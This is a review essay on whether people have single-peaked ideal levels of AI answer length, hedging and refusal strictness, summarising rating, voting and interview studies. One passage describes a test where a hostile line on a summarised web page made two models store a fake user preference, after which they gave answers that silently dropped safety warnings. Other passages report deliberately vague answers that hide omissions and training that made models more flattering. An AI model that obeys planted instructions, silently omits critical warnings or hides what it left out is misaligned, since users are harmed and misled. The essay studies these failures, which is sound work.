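In a test of length, longer answers should contain more facts, added in a controlled way. If a 400-word answer contained exactly the same facts as a 100-word one, the extra words would only give a person more to read, and she would probably prefer the shortest version. A better method is to list the points in order of importance and have each longer answer add the next ones, with the same tone and layout throughout. For hedging, the answer can stay the same while the number of caveats grows. Refusal strictness has to be tested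 on a batch of requests, because the assistant either answers or refuses any single request. The levels could be assistants that refuse none of ten requests, or the riskiest two, four, six or eight.

Comparing all ten pairs of our five lengths five times each requires reading 31,000 words, which takes about two hours at 250 words a minute. Comparing only neighbouring lengths takes 45 minutes but is less able to detect random clicking. A participant who sees the same texts again may remember her earlier choices, so some repetitions should use new requests of the same kind. Researchers should then report results for each person and compare the number of apparent valleys with the number that error alone would produce.

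The researcher has to repeat all of this on several topics, because a person could have one peak on each topic and still have two on a global setting. To test the global setting, the researcher could show the person batches of answers on mixed topics, with every answer in a batch at the same level, and ask which batch she prefers.

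## Do people have an ideal response length?

Many people probably have an ideal response length, but the evidence is indirect. The studies discussed here use ratings, votes, chat logs and interviews in which many other things varied along with length. Most estimate a single effect of length for a whole group, and none had one person judge the same answer at five or more lengths.

Early work suggested that people prefer longer responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that reward models favour longer responses. (This Chen is not the Chen of PAL.) That finding reflects judgments of an earlier generation of answers, and people may feel differently about the longer ones that assistants write today.

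Some ratings also reflect annotators' instructions rather than their taste. Under the *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines, annotators should usually not let length directly affect their preference, but should slightly prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses. Words about length or detail appear in 31.2% of the annotators' written justifications, but that figure includes both "concise" and "thorough", so it doesn't show whether length counted for or against a response. If a reward model trained on these data tended to score shorter answers higher, the guideline could be the reason.

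### Ratings of short answers

The PRISM dataset better reflects what ordinary people like. Its 1,500 participants, recruited in late 2023, included samples of 300 each from the US and the UK that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then held several conversations, some about anything they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial topic. In each conversation, they typed an opening message, saw replies from up to four of 21 language models and rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants did not see.

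Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these ratings, from 1,396 people. They compared only replies to the same message from the same person, so the effect of length can't come from generous raters or easy questions. They also adjusted for the model that wrote the reply, its position on the screen and eleven other features of the text, such as headings, refusal language and similarity to the message. With these adjustments, a reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. This was the strongest association of any feature, followed by similarity to the message at 3.69 points. But a person's best and worst ratings in a conversation were typically 52 points apart, so length accounts for only a modest part of what people liked.

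The pattern continued later in the conversations, when participants rated pairs of replies from a single model. The longer reply scored 1.84 points higher for each standard deviation of difference in length.

Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the word count. Such a line cannot rise and then fall, so the analysis could not have found an ideal length even if every participant had one. The result therefore does not show that these people wanted answers to be as long as possible.

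PRISM's replies were also very short. PRISM instructed the models to stay under 50 words, partly to keep length from swaying the ratings and partly to reduce the burden on participants. The median reply in the analysis had 57 words. Most people's ideal length may well have been longer than most of the replies they saw.

The unhurried and hurried readers from earlier sections have ideal points of 450 and 200 words. If they had rated only replies of 30, 60 and 120 words, the unhurried reader would have valued them at 4.1, 6.7 and 9.8, and the hurried reader at 3.5, 5.5 and 7.4. From these ratings, both would have appeared to always prefer longer replies, although the hurried reader likes an 800-word reply less than no answer.

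PRISM is also poorly suited to testing whether scores fall for the longest replies. About 13% of the replies broke off mid-sentence because they hit a length cap, and these were presumably among the longest. If the longest replies had scored badly, the missing endings could have been the cause. Chen and colleagues adjust for this by counting a broken-off ending as a coherence defect, separate from length.

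After each conversation, participants rated the reply they had liked best on seven qualities. When that reply was longer than the others, they tended to rate it as more factual, more informative and covering more viewpoints. These associations were small, at 0.09 of a standard deviation each. They fit the idea that early words bring a benefit, but nobody checked independently whether the longer replies contained more correct facts, so they may only have seemed more informative.

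People also rewarded length more for some requests than for others. The length weight (the rating points associated with one standard deviation of response length) was 1.38 points higher for each standard deviation increase in the length of the opening message. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in conversations where participants could choose any topic. Someone who writes a long message or raises a disputed question presumably needs a fuller answer. However, a higher length weight can mean that the person's ideal length is further away or that they care more about length, and these data don't separate the two.

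### Asking for more and asking for less

A request for a longer answer is better evidence of a person's ideal point than a slope is, because it places the ideal above the length she got. PRISM's participants could comment after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues ran a rule-based search of these comments. They detected at least one request for a longer or more detailed answer from 24% of participants, and at least one for a shorter answer from 7%.

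Both shares are probably too low, because the rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that an independent coder found in a sample. They missed indirect requests, such as a wish for more examples. About three quarters of the requests they did detect were genuine. Even so, the imbalance is what we would expect if most people's ideal length was above that of PRISM's usual reply. Ideals seem to differ, since the 7% found at least one reply too long even though the replies were unusually short.

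People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This also held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, so people were not just explaining ratings they had already given.

On the main estimate, someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would have a length weight about 6.2 points below that of someone who never asked for a change, slightly more than enough to cancel the average weight of 5.56. This is an extrapolation, since few people can have asked so consistently. But it suggests that even the people who most wanted short answers were close to indifferent about length among PRISM's replies.

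Oddly, a request had no detectable link with the ratings in the same conversation. One possible reason is that people complain about the length of a reply they chose. A woman who picks the longest of four replies because it is the most informative may then write that it was too long. Her rating counts in favour of length despite her complaint. Both can be sincere, because she might have liked a shorter reply with the same content best, and none of the four models offered one.

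PRISM's survey asked participants how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, but it did not ask about length. The relative importance they gave to these qualities did not predict their length weights. A developer who wants to know a user's ideal response length therefore has to ask about it or observe how the user reacts to different lengths.

### When answers are already long

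Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, runs a project called HUMAINE in which members of the public in the UK and the US talk to two anonymous models and pick a winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models up to June 2026. A side's odds of winning were 6% lower for each standard deviation by which it was more verbose, or 4% lower after adjusting for each model's overall strength. With that adjustment, a side that was one standard deviation more verbose would have a 49% chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

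Prolific also reports that only about 15% of winners were "the wordier answer". The odds ratios imply that longer and shorter answers won nearly equally often, so the 15% presumably counts only winners that were wordier by some margin. The verbosity scores came from a language model rather than a word count, so they may partly measure padding.

People's comments suggest that they care about length, even though its average effect is near zero. For models that give deep answers, Prolific found that the same trait topped the lists of both strengths ("more thorough") and weaknesses ("walls of text"). Some voters complained of "a thesis every time" but chose that model anyway, while others found a concise model "too stingy". Prolific concludes that people reward the information in a response rather than its word count.

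That fits the account in which the benefit of length levels off while the burden keeps growing. It also means that the effect of length depends on what the words are for. For *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, two researchers marked up 500 responses by hand and found that the core answer made up only about 42% of the text, while about 18% was irrelevant. The models in that study are now old, but the findings show that someone who dislikes a long answer may be objecting to what it contains rather than to its length.

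Ideal points in the middle of the range could also produce HUMAINE's flat average. If answers are now about as long as people want, the longer of two is as likely to overshoot a person's ideal as to come closer to it. Among PRISM's short replies, the longer one would usually be closer. Together, the two sets of results look like a curve in which preference rises with length and then levels off. This comparison is loose, since PRISM's participants rated single replies while HUMAINE's judged whole conversations with different models. A flat average could also come from a mix of people like Ann and Ben, some of whom always want shorter answers and others always longer ones.

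Longer answers may also help less, at least for people who are already confused. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) studied undergraduates' chat logs with an AI tutor in a course on artificial intelligence for *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*. In 1,718 cases, a student showed confusion, received an answer and then wrote again. These answers averaged 442 words, almost eight times PRISM's median. Each extra 100 words was associated with 20% lower odds that the student's next message showed understanding and 10% higher odds that the student was still confused.

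After the shortest quarter of answers, 16.2% of the next messages showed understanding, compared with 6.1% after the longest quarter. Answers that contained an analogy, comparison or example had about twice the odds of being followed by a message that showed understanding, even after Sharmin and colleagues adjusted for length.

If the extra words prolonged the confusion, answers would become less helpful beyond some length, and a confused student's ideal length would be well below the average. But the study is correlational. The tutor may have written more when the problem was harder, in which case the difficulty would explain both the long answer and the lasting confusion. The measure of understanding is also rough, because it includes students who moved to a new topic without showing further confusion, and some of them may have given up. The students were also not asked which length they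 preferred.

In a small study, *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) interviewed people as they asked prototypes of a Google chatbot their own health questions. In the second round, which had 11 participants, one prototype tended to give long answers. People more often scanned these for relevant parts, whereas first-round participants had more often read the whole answer. Yet when the interviewers asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers.

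This need not be a contradiction, because skimming reduces the burden of each extra word and so raises the ideal length. If the unhurried reader could halve the burden of each word by skimming and still get the full benefit, her ideal length would rise from 450 words to 950.

People who skim long answers also lose some of the benefit. In Sayres and colleagues' second round, the chatbot asked participants questions to learn more about their condition, but only one of ten answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others thought they were rhetorical. These people may have liked long answers partly because they didn't know what they had skipped.

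### Does the ideal stay put?

A person can have single-peaked preferences over the length of each answer and still have no fixed ideal length, if the peak changes from one request or one month to the next. A length setting is useful to her only if her preferences are stable enough for one value to suit her for a while.

PRISM provides some evidence that a person's preference about length is stable. Chen and colleagues separated the variation in length weights into stable differences between people and changes from one conversation to the next for the same person. The average length weight is 0.23, and the standard deviation between people is 0.17. They found larger stable differences between people for length than for any of the other eleven features. These differences remained after they accounted for some people habitually writing long messages, which call for long answers.

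The standard deviation between one person's conversations is also 0.17, so how much someone rewards length varies about as much from one conversation to the next as it does between people. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about 9% of people lean towards shorter replies on average, and people lean that way in about 17% of conversations. These slopes still only describe preferences among short replies. They would differ between someone whose ideal is 40 words and someone whose ideal is 400, but also between two people with the same ideal who care about length to different degrees.

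Measuring any one person's length weight proved almost impossible because participants had a median of only six conversations. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the length weight in each, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.02. Six conversations are too few for this test to detect stable tastes in length, since the correlation was only 0.04 even in simulations with exactly the amount of stable variation they had estimated. The case for stability therefore rests on the full statistical model, and a second method that makes fewer assumptions could not rule out that there is no stable variation.

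Information about the person also barely improved predictions of their choices. A model with the same weights for everybody ordered 65.8% of pairs of replies correctly. Adding what each person had written about length and formatting in their other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points. No other kind of personal information helped more, and each person's own estimated feature weights did not help at all. A more flexible model, still the same for everybody, gained 1.11 points. Unlike a linear model, it can fit a curved effect of length, but it can also fit curved effects of other features and interactions between features, so the gain is not evidence of an ideal length.

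Kirk and colleagues recruited 530 of PRISM's participants again two years later. They had used the original ratings to train two versions of Llama, an open model from Meta. One version learned from everyone's ratings together. The other also learned a separate code for each participant, meant to capture that person's taste. Each participant then talked to four versions without knowing which was which: the two trained ones, an untrained one, and one whose instructions included a description of the participant. People preferred the two trained versions to the others, but the personal version was only marginally better than the shared one.

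This result could mean that tastes had changed in two years, that people's tastes are similar, or that a handful of old conversations contained too little information about any one person. The simulations by Chen and colleagues make the last explanation quite plausible, and too little information would produce the same result even if nobody's ideal length had changed. In any case, the personal version was meant to learn all of a person's tastes, of which length is only one.

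The experiment does show that training a model on ratings of short answers can make it more verbose, as happened with both trained versions. In PRISM, longer replies usually got better ratings, and ratings of 57-word replies contain little information about when a reply becomes too long. People preferred the trained versions, but not necessarily for their length. The training had also made them more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and Kirk and colleagues note that people reward both traits in short tests.

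HUMAINE shows the same gap for individuals. How a person reaches a verdict is fairly stable. Someone whose ratings once showed a given pattern, such as one model winning on every dimension, was on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again. But knowing a person's past judgments barely helped Prolific predict which answer they would choose, and its accuracy levelled off at about 66%, almost exactly the figure for PRISM. Prolific has not yet had the same people repeat the same comparisons, so it can't tell how much of what it failed to predict is stable taste and how much is noise.

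### An assistant that remembers "short"

Several assistants now store what a user tells them and apply it to later conversations. A user who once asks for short answers may therefore change all her later conversations, although she had only one kind of request in mind. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested how this affects the content of answers.

Cahyono wrote a benchmark of 100 everyday decisions with the help of AI models. In each, the assistant's memory contains a fact that creates a risk, and the user asks a question without mentioning the risk. For example, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and a good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide. He then added the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the memory and had two other AI models check whether the answers still contained the critical points.

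| Model | Answers missing a critical point, no stored preference | With the stored preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

The share rose in all five models. Between 78% and 96% of the answers that left out a point gave no sign of the omission. Cahyono designed the questions to contain a hidden risk, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The comparison still isolates the effect of the stored line, because nothing else differs.

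Models can also act on a preference the user never stated. In another test, the models summarised a web page containing a hostile line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek saved a dislike of long answers and warnings as the user's own preference every time. Gemini's median answer then fell from 482 words to four. It answered the question about the generator with "Under an eave or awning", and 93% of its answers missed a critical point.

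This makes it harder to infer an ideal length from ratings. Someone who likes quick answers might rate those five words highly because she can't tell from them that a warning is missing. If she knew, she would surely want the extra sentence. The length she thinks is ideal can therefore be shorter than the length she would prefer with full information. A reader who takes length as a sign of substance can make the opposite error and overrate long answers.

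In another run with the same stored preference, Gemini kept a warning about distance in a 23-word answer, so brevity itself was not the problem. Cahyono therefore tested two remedies, using a memory that described the user as anxious and fond of short answers and a question that asked the model to keep it simple. The first, an instruction never to leave out important information and to mention any cuts, mostly led models to admit omissions rather than avoid them. Gemini's silent omissions fell from 54% of answers to 5%, but 58% of its answers still missed a critical point, down from 68%. The second remedy worked better in four of the five models. It had the model first list the points the user must know, without looking at her preferences, and only then shorten the answer, so that the preference for short answers affected everything except those points.

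## Do people have an ideal amount of hedging?

Answers can be ordered by word count, but hedging has no obvious measure because the word covers several different things. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether she can take two medicines together. The assistant could say it is unsure of its answer, add a disclaimer that this is not medical advice, warn her that the combination causes drowsiness, or explain that doctors disagree. She might want every warning but no disclaimers.

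PRISM's ratings suggest that people react differently to different kinds of hedging. Chen and colleagues counted phrases from fixed lists in each reply. Phrases that introduce other viewpoints, such as "some people argue", were associated with ratings 0.65 points higher per standard deviation. Phrases of caution, such as "consult a doctor" or "it is important to note", had almost no association with ratings. Phrases such as "as an AI" and "I cannot provide" were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower.

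These lists are crude because the "as an AI" list mixes disclaimers with refusals, the caution list mixes disclaimers with warnings about real dangers, and no list counts plain doubt such as "I'm not sure" or "probably". Viewpoint phrases also lost their advantage when participants compared two replies from the same model. Still, a control that raised every kind of hedging at once would combine things that users value differently, which can make a user like a middle setting less than the settings on either side, as with length and headings.

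Expressed uncertainty on its own looks more like a single scale. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* that a single linear feature in a model's internal representations governs how much uncertainty its wording expresses. In principle, a developer could turn this feature up or down.

Readers may disagree about what a given level of hedging means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, about ways for a chatbot to show its confidence. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

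### Hedging when unsure

A person may want a rule about when to hedge, the natural one being to hedge when unsure, rather than a fixed number of hedges per answer. People do think in such rules. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that when PRISM's participants were asked to write instructions for an AI, they often distinguished what it should do by default from what it should do on request.

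How unsure the assistant should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a needless hedge costs the user 1, because she wastes time checking a correct answer, and an unhedged error costs her 3. If p is the chance that the answer is right, a hedge costs her p on average and leaving it out costs her 3(1 − p). She wants the hedge whenever

p < 3(1 − p),

which means whenever the answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. If an unhedged error costs her 9, she wants a hedge below 90%.

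In general, if a needless hedge costs c and an unhedged error costs L, her ideal cut-off is L/(L + c). It rises with the stakes and falls if hedges annoy her more. With c = 2 and L = 3, for example, it is 60%. (If an error still costs her something when the assistant hedges it, L is the part of the cost that the hedge saves.)

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought that low confidence in a correct answer would be confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong answer would be a serious failure. One participant said he would probably stop using AI if that happened.

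People may mind confident errors less than they predict, though. Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each judged a chatbot's response about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The response came with one of several indicators of confidence or sources, or with none. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the response seemed, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the response was right. However, nobody in the experiment had acted on a wrong answer, so errors did them little harm.

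### When the rule gives one peak

The table shows how much hedging saves the user in total, compared with no hedging, for five answers whose chances of being right are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95%. With a threshold setting for doubt, the assistant hedges the least certain answer first, then the next least certain, and so on. In the last column, the assistant misjudges its own certainty and hedges the answers in the order 50%, 80%, 95%, 60%, 70%.

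| Answers hedged | Saving if an error costs 3 | Saving if an error costs 9 | Saving if an error costs 3 and the order is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 0.8 |

If hedges are added in the right order, the user's preferences have a single peak, at three hedges when the penalty for an error is 3 and at four when it is 9. A setting that treats all answers alike can only hedge all five or none. When the penalty is 3, hedging all five reduces her loss by 0.8, less than half the reduction from three well-placed hedges.

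Whether a user's preference has a single peak depends on the order in which the assistant hedges its answers. Suppose an unhedged error lowers the user's score by 3 points, and hedging an answer raises the score by 3 − 4p on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. If the assistant hedges the answers with the lowest p first, each further hedge helps less than the one before, so the score has a single peak. In the wrong order, the score can rise, dip at three hedges and rise again.

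The condition for a single peak is therefore that the model's more confident answers are more likely to be right, assuming every error is equally bad for the user. The model doesn't have to be well calibrated, so its stated percentages don't have to match how often it is right. A model that reports 90% for the first answer and 99% for the last is badly overconfident about the first but still ranks the two correctly, so the user would only have to choose a higher number on the dial.

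If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, every hedge would have the same average benefit, so her ideal would be at one end of the scale, with hedges on every answer or on none. These five answers are right 71% of the time on average, so she would want all five hedged when the penalty for an error is 3.

Current models meet the condition only roughly. Ji and colleagues found that the uncertainty in a model's wording correlates only moderately with its actual uncertainty. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, also doubt that the phrases a model uses to express confidence reliably show how confident it is.

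Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, show that a model's confidence can fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. They studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out of 24 similar ones. The model assigned its own moves an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of them were right. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was gave better estimates. When a correct move and a wrong one were chosen at random, the model was more confident about the correct one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

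The models' stated uncertainty rose when the instructions were vague, as it should. But when the set contained other pieces that fitted the description, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% and stated uncertainty hardly changed. An assistant that hedged based on its stated uncertainty would therefore fail to hedge many of the mistakes it made when several pieces fitted the description.

Poelitz and colleagues then tested how badly placed hedges affect people. They showed 210 participants recorded moves and asked whether they would accept them. Participants who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell correct moves from wrong ones. Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and added a hedge to moves the researchers knew to be wrong. This group accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the correct ones. Part of this improvement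 came from the descriptions, and no real assistant can identify exactly which of its moves are wrong.

Another group saw the same descriptions and the same kind of hedge, but the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went. That uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying errors. These participants deferred to the hedges without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Messages in the two hedged conditions were almost equally long, at about 38 words, so the difference lay in where the hedges went.

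*What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) also supports hedging by rule. People judged the accuracy of a model's answers better when the wording of its explanations more closely matched its internal confidence.

This evidence shows that well-placed hedges help people judge an answer, not that people like them. Some users want that help. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that if he knew the chatbot's confidence, he would know "how much research I should put in myself". If every answer had the same hedge, he couldn't use it to decide which ones to check. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also used uncertainty as a cue, but several complained that they could not tell where the figures came from. People who don't know what a hedge is based on may judge it by its tone.

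### Low, medium and high uncertainty

Xu, Song and Lee (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing whether people have an ideal amount of hedging. Their 156 participants played Codenames, a game of guessing words from hints, with help from a simulated AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance in the game were all highest with medium uncertainty, whether or not the AI's help was accurate.

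We would expect this result if most people's ideal lay in the middle, but each level was shown to different people, so the result describes only the group. The group could still be split between people who prefer confidence and people who prefer doubt, as Ann and Ben were when both found medium nearly as good as their favourites. The experiment makes it unlikely that everyone likes medium uncertainty least, because medium would then have had the lowest average.

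People preferred medium hedging regardless of the assistant's accuracy, which is a little surprising because someone who follows the cut-off rule would want more hedging from a less accurate assistant. With only three levels, though, people's ideal could have shifted and still been closest to medium. Mistakes in a word game also matter little, so the result may not carry over to medical questions.

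One small study had each person compare three levels of tone, rather than of doubt. For a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Comparing Trust in Large Language Models using the game Codenames*, van Schelven (2026) had 19 Dutch adults play Codenames with an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic assistant and rank them by usefulness. All three assistants gave hints generated from the same instructions and differed only in their comments on the game.

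Of the 19 participants, 14 ranked the neutral assistant first and only two ranked it last, so 17 rankings were single-peaked. If participants had ranked the assistants at random, about six would have put the neutral one last, and the chance of two or fewer doing so would have been about 2%. This is decent evidence that few of these people preferred both extremes of tone to the middle. But the neutral assistant was also meant to be an analyst, so participants may have liked its analysis rather than its position between the other two.

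Users may also dislike a level of hedging that helps them. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues (2024) found that first-person hedges in AI search answers made users' own answers more accurate. The hedges also lowered users' confidence in the AI's answer and their willingness to act on it. The ideal amount of hedging could therefore be lower when estimated from users' satisfaction than from their performance. Comparing answers with and without hedges can't show whether preferences peak somewhere in between.

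A better test would be modeled on the table of five answers. A researcher could show each person batches in which the assistant hedges no answers, only the least certain answer, the two least certain, and so on. The researcher would then reveal which answers were wrong and ask which batch the person would rather have had.

### Disclaimers and warnings

Disclaimers are easier to treat as a simple quantity than stated doubt, because a disclaimer such as "This is not medical advice" has the same wording whether the answer is right or wrong. The first disclaimer may remind a reader to see a doctor, but a second only gives her more to read. Her ideal number is therefore probably zero or one, which would give her preference a single peak at or near the bottom of the scale.

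Even the first disclaimer may add little if the reader is already wary. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people were sceptical of the medical responses whichever indicator they saw.

Warnings are different because each can describe a separate danger. The person with the generator in Cahyono's benchmark needs a warning about carbon monoxide even if the assistant has already warned about noise. If the assistant lists dangers in order of importance, each further warning is worth less to a user than the last, so her preference over the number of warnings has a single peak. The peak depends on how many serious dangers there are, so no fixed number of warnings will suit all her questions.

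In PRISM, caution phrases, which include disclaimers and warnings, had an average effect close to zero. A reply with one standard deviation more of them scored 0.05 points higher, with a standard error of 0.16, so the true figure is probably between −0.3 and 0.4. The corresponding figure for length was 5.56. Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, so they were in effect comparing replies of the same length. People seem to have valued words of caution about as much as the words they replaced.

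An average near zero could come from very different individual preferences, as these invented ratings show.

| Reader | No caution phrases | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to caution | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Likes caution | 56 | 60 | 64 |
| Dislikes caution | 64 | 60 | 56 |
| Likes exactly one phrase | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| Likes none or two | 62 | 58 | 62 |

A reader who likes caution and one who dislikes it cancel each other out. A reader who likes exactly one hedging phrase has an ideal point in the middle, while one who likes either none or two has a low point there. Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line here too, so they could not have distinguished either of the last two readers from someone who is indifferent.

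Opposite tastes cancel out in some studies of uncertainty. *Why Bother Me Again?* describes an experiment in which Ratcliff and Wicke (2023) measured how much people want to hear about uncertainty and then showed them science news. Disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect, but readers who wanted to hear about it trusted the scientists more when the story disclosed it. Readers who didn't want to hear about it found the story less credible when an outside scientist pointed out the uncertainty.

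PRISM contains little sign of such a split over caution phrases. The standard deviation between people was 0.046 for these phrases, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the same scale, it was 0.17 for length, and the method could detect a standard deviation of 0.08 for lists and headings. If half the participants had rewarded caution phrases as strongly as the average participant rewarded length, and the other half had punished them as strongly, the method would very probably have detected the split. It could have missed weaker differences.

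People who said that safety mattered more to them also did not reward caution phrases detectably more than others did. They may not have seen these phrases as a sign of safety, since replies with more caution phrases did not get higher safety ratings.

Better evidence suggests that the value of caution depends on the request. The effect of caution phrases rose by 0.49 points for each standard deviation increase in the length of the participant's opening message. Since the average effect was near zero, this suggests that people mildly disliked caution in replies to short messages and mildly liked it in replies to long ones. A long message may describe a situation where a caveat is relevant, while a caveat may only distract from the answer to a quick question.

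## Do people have an ideal refusal strictness?

People mostly dislike it when an assistant refuses their requests, but some also want assistants to have limits. Both attitudes are consistent with people having an ideal refusal strictness, but no study discussed here tested for one by having a person compare several levels of strictness. The studies measured reactions to single responses or general views on how an AI should behave.

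### Five responses to the same request

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of responding to a request. A flat refusal declines without a reason, an explained refusal gives one, and a redirection declines but offers related information. A partial answer sounds cooperative but is deliberately vague, without disclosing that anything was left out. A full answer provides everything requested.

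The 480 participants, all in the US, each rated eight responses, for a total of 3,840 ratings. For each request, they were asked to imagine having a particular motive. For example, they might imagine asking how to make fire without matches because they were preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, calculated from Zheng and colleagues' regression. It lists the responses from least to most compliant, as judged by participants.

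| Response | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.51 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.41 | 5.34 |
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.35 | 5.96 |

Full answers ranked first on every measure, partial answers second and flat refusals last, so average preference peaks at the permissive end of the scale. Participants were far more satisfied with partial answers than with any kind of refusal, although in theory a vague answer can be worse than either a full answer or a refusal.

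The order of the two middle refusals is less clear, and neither order gives every measure a single peak. Participants rated redirections as 0.26 points more compliant than explained refusals. In that order, average satisfaction has a valley at redirection that is only 0.06 points deep, but transparency has one that is 0.67 points deep. Swapping the two responses removes both valleys but creates one in helpfulness, because participants found redirections more helpful than explained refusals.

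This is probably because these refusals differ in two respects, with one offering a reason but no help and the other offering help but no reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies refusals by what the model does, what reason it gives and how it words the refusal. A model might cite its own rules, for example, or tell the user that the request is wrong. A strictness control that changed the wording along with the number of refusals would have the same problem as a length control that adds headings.

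Zheng and colleagues' data can't show individual preference curves, because each participant saw each type of refusal only once, and each time on a different subject. If a participant liked a redirection about privacy less than a flat refusal about offensive jokes, the difference in subject could be the cause. Each person's full answers and refusals also came with different motives. Half the participants got full answers when their motive was harmless and refusals when it was harmful, and the other half got the reverse.

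The requests also covered a narrow range of risk. They included "How do vaccines work?" and a question about the benefits of a balanced diet. A person who wants an assistant to refuse to explain how to make a bomb would still want answers to these. All 20 requests could fall below her cut-off for refusal. She would then prefer the full answer every time, even though her ideal strictness is well above zero. Zheng and colleagues varied how fully the chatbot answered a request, whereas a threshold setting determines which requests it answers.

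The high ratings for partial answers may not carry over to real use either. The participants didn't need the information, so a vague answer did them little harm. It would matter more to someone who has to decide tonight whether to combine two medicines. The partial answers also gave no sign that anything had been left out, yet participants rated them as slightly more transparent than refusals that openly gave a reason. Participants might have liked these answers less if they had known what was missing.

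Users of current assistants rarely see partial compliance. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found that the models complied fully 17% of the time and partially only 4% of the time. Training may be one cause. Zheng and colleagues scored the five responses with six reward models, which often rated partial answers lowest of the four alternatives to a full answer. A developer who used reward models to study people's preferences could therefore find a dip at partial answers that the people themselves did not show, at least on average.

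### Refusals in real conversations

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena put any question they like to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Pasch (2025) studied about 50,000 of these votes. According to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, Pasch found that responses that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for responses that didn't. Pasch did not adjust for other differences between the responses or the prompts, so the refusals may not account for the whole gap.

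Even if it does, a researcher can learn little from the votes about where a voter's ideal cut-off lies, because she votes only on her own requests. If she wants an assistant to refuse only things she would never ask for, she will vote against every refusal she meets, as would someone who wants no refusals. To tell these two kinds of voter apart, a researcher would have to show them other people's requests.

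Kireyev measured behaviour instead of votes. Because models generate text with some randomness, a model may answer a prompt but refuse an almost identical one. Kireyev used this to compare what users did after a refusal and after an answer to nearly the same prompt. The data came from logs of real conversations with 15 models and included only prompts with at least a slight sign of risk. Kireyev could estimate the effect of a refusal precisely for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

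Sending another message is an imperfect sign that a user liked the last response. She may write again because she is annoyed and wants to retry, which is how Kireyev explains the one sizeable estimate in the opposite direction. She may also leave after an answer because it gave her what she needed. Both behaviours would make users seem to dislike refusals less than they do.

This method relies on randomness in whether a model refuses a request, but that randomness also blurs the model's cut-off. If the model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it, a user who wants a slightly stricter or looser cut-off may struggle to notice the difference.

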